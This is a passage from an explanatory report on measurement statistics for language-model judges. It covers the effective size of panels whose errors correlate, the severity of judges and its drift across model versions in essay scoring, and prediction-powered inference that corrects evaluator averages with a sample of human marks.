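Adding language models to a panel is cheap, but ten models may provide much less information than ten people if they make the same mistakes. The effective size of a panel is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. Suppose each of $k$ raters has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters correlate at $\phi$. The variance of their average is

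$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\phi\big).$$

An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}.$$

However many raters join the panel, its effective size can't exceed $1/\phi$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human ratings per item. Kohli counted a model's label as an error when it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models had an effective size of 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective size above 2.6.

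The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and an estimated 94% for nine independent models of the same quality. On the SNLI items, the panel did worse than the best single model (77.7% versus 84.2%). All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items but were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model did not help (70.7% accuracy), because it assumes that the models err independently and their errors were correlated.

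Part of this correlation comes from the items, because when people are almost evenly divided on an item, all the models that choose the slightly less popular label count as wrong. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item had an effective size of only 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure. But the models did little better on items where at least 80% of people agreed, with an effective size of 2.67.

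*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how well a panel of models reproduces the share of people who choose each label, which is the more relevant question for the company. It uses the three ChaosNLI collections. The shares from $m$ randomly chosen people have an expected squared error of $J/m$, where $J$ is larger when people are more divided. A panel of models whose shares have a squared error of $E$ is therefore as accurate as $J/E$ people.

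By this measure, 32 language models were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth an estimated 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. On toxicity ratings, a somewhat different set of 32 models was worth 1.5 people. Five people chosen at random would therefore estimate acceptance percentages better than the 32 models combined, at least on tasks like these. If the company simply averaged its five raters with 32 models, the models would make up 86% of the average.

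Choosing models that make different errors helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with less accurate models whose errors differed. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

### Strict models and changing versions

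Language models also differ in severity, often more than trained people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 models' scores for 977 practice essays for a Brazilian exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest scored 189 points below them. But all 12 models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have missed the 219-point spread. On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

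Severity can also change when a provider updates a model. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. If the company switched its evaluator to a new version, its assistant's scores could rise or fall sharply even if the assistant hadn't changed. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

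A set of essays with human scores can correct most of the difference in severity. Subtracting each model's average error on 100 such essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and using only ten reduced it to 167. Most of the error remained because the models also ranked the essays differently from the human scores. With a passing score of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. These error rates are approximate because the human scores came from practice websites, with one score per essay and no record of who gave it.

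As with people, repeated scores from the same model don't correct for its severity. Using several models helps more. In a small safety benchmark with three judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 43.8% of the variance in the overall score to the choice of judge.

### Combining a few human marks with many model scores

Suppose the company wants the average acceptance rate of 10,000 answers, but its raters can mark only 200. It could have its evaluator score all 10,000, but the evaluator may be too generous. Prediction-powered inference uses the human marks to measure the evaluator's average error and then removes it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that survey statisticians have long used the same estimator under another name. With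 a simple random sample of $n$ out of $N$ answers, it is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the evaluator's score for answer $i$ and $y_i$ is the panel's acceptance percentage.

Suppose the evaluator's average score is 80% on all 10,000 answers. On the 200 answers that the panel also marked, the evaluator's average is 77% and the panel accepted 72%. The evaluator scored this sample 5 points higher than the panel did, so the estimate of the panel's acceptance rate on all 10,000 answers is $80 + (72 - 77) = 75\%$.

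This corrects the average but leaves the evaluator's score for any single answer unchanged. The company could subtract 5 points from every score, but if the evaluator is 20 points too generous on medical answers and accurate on the rest, the new scores would be wrong for both groups.

The corrected estimate is more precise than one from human marks alone if the evaluator predicts those marks well. Ignoring severity, the panel's percentages have a variance of 0.07, so their average over 200 answers has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. In the earlier example, the evaluator's errors against these percentages had a variance of 0.0404, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0404/200}$, or 1.4 points. The evaluator must not have trained on these marks.

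The benefit depends on how the company divides its human marks. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for two ways of dividing 1,000 marks, again leaving out severity.

| Human marks | People only | With the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, 5 marks each | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 answers, 1 mark each | 1.4 | 1.3 |

One mark per answer is better in both columns, but the evaluator then adds little because most of the remaining error comes from the marks themselves, and an evaluator can't predict a rater's slips.

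In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used a similar correction with both five-vote and one-vote labels. They had three language models estimate the probability of each category for news sentences, online comments and protest reports, then used a sample of human labels to correct estimates of how the categories differed between groups, such as left-leaning and centrist news outlets. On news sentences, the typical error was 12.4 percentage points with human labels alone, from 100 sentences with five votes each. It fell to between 10.4 and 11.3 when they trained a small statistical model to combine a language model's probabilities with the labels. On protest reports, with 450 single labels, it fell from 5.2 to between 4.1 and 4.3. The method reduced the error with both kinds of label, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show which kind is better.

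The plain correction can also make an estimate worse. On the online comments, two of the three language models gave larger errors with it than the human labels did alone. If an evaluator's scores vary for reasons that have little to do with the human marks, the correction adds that variation to the estimate. Kawano and colleagues describe a tuned version that limits this problem:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

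The analyst estimates $\lambda$ from how well the evaluator's scores predict the marks. With $\lambda = 1$, the company's estimate is 75%, as before. It falls to 73.5% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 72% with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves out the evaluator's scores.

Both versions need a sample in which every answer had a known chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of violating this requirement, using a collection of AI conversations whose users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analyzed the samples as if they were random. The average satisfaction scores were biased, and larger samples did not remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because the evaluator's errors on the selected responses are not typical of its errors on the rest. The company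 has the same problem if its raters mark only answers that users complained about.

Any bias in the panel also biases the estimate. If the five raters are too strict, the method moves the evaluator's average toward their standard. When the calculation includes rater severity, adding the evaluator lowers the standard error for the company's 200 answers only from 4.8 to 4.7 points. Doubling the panel would lower it much more.
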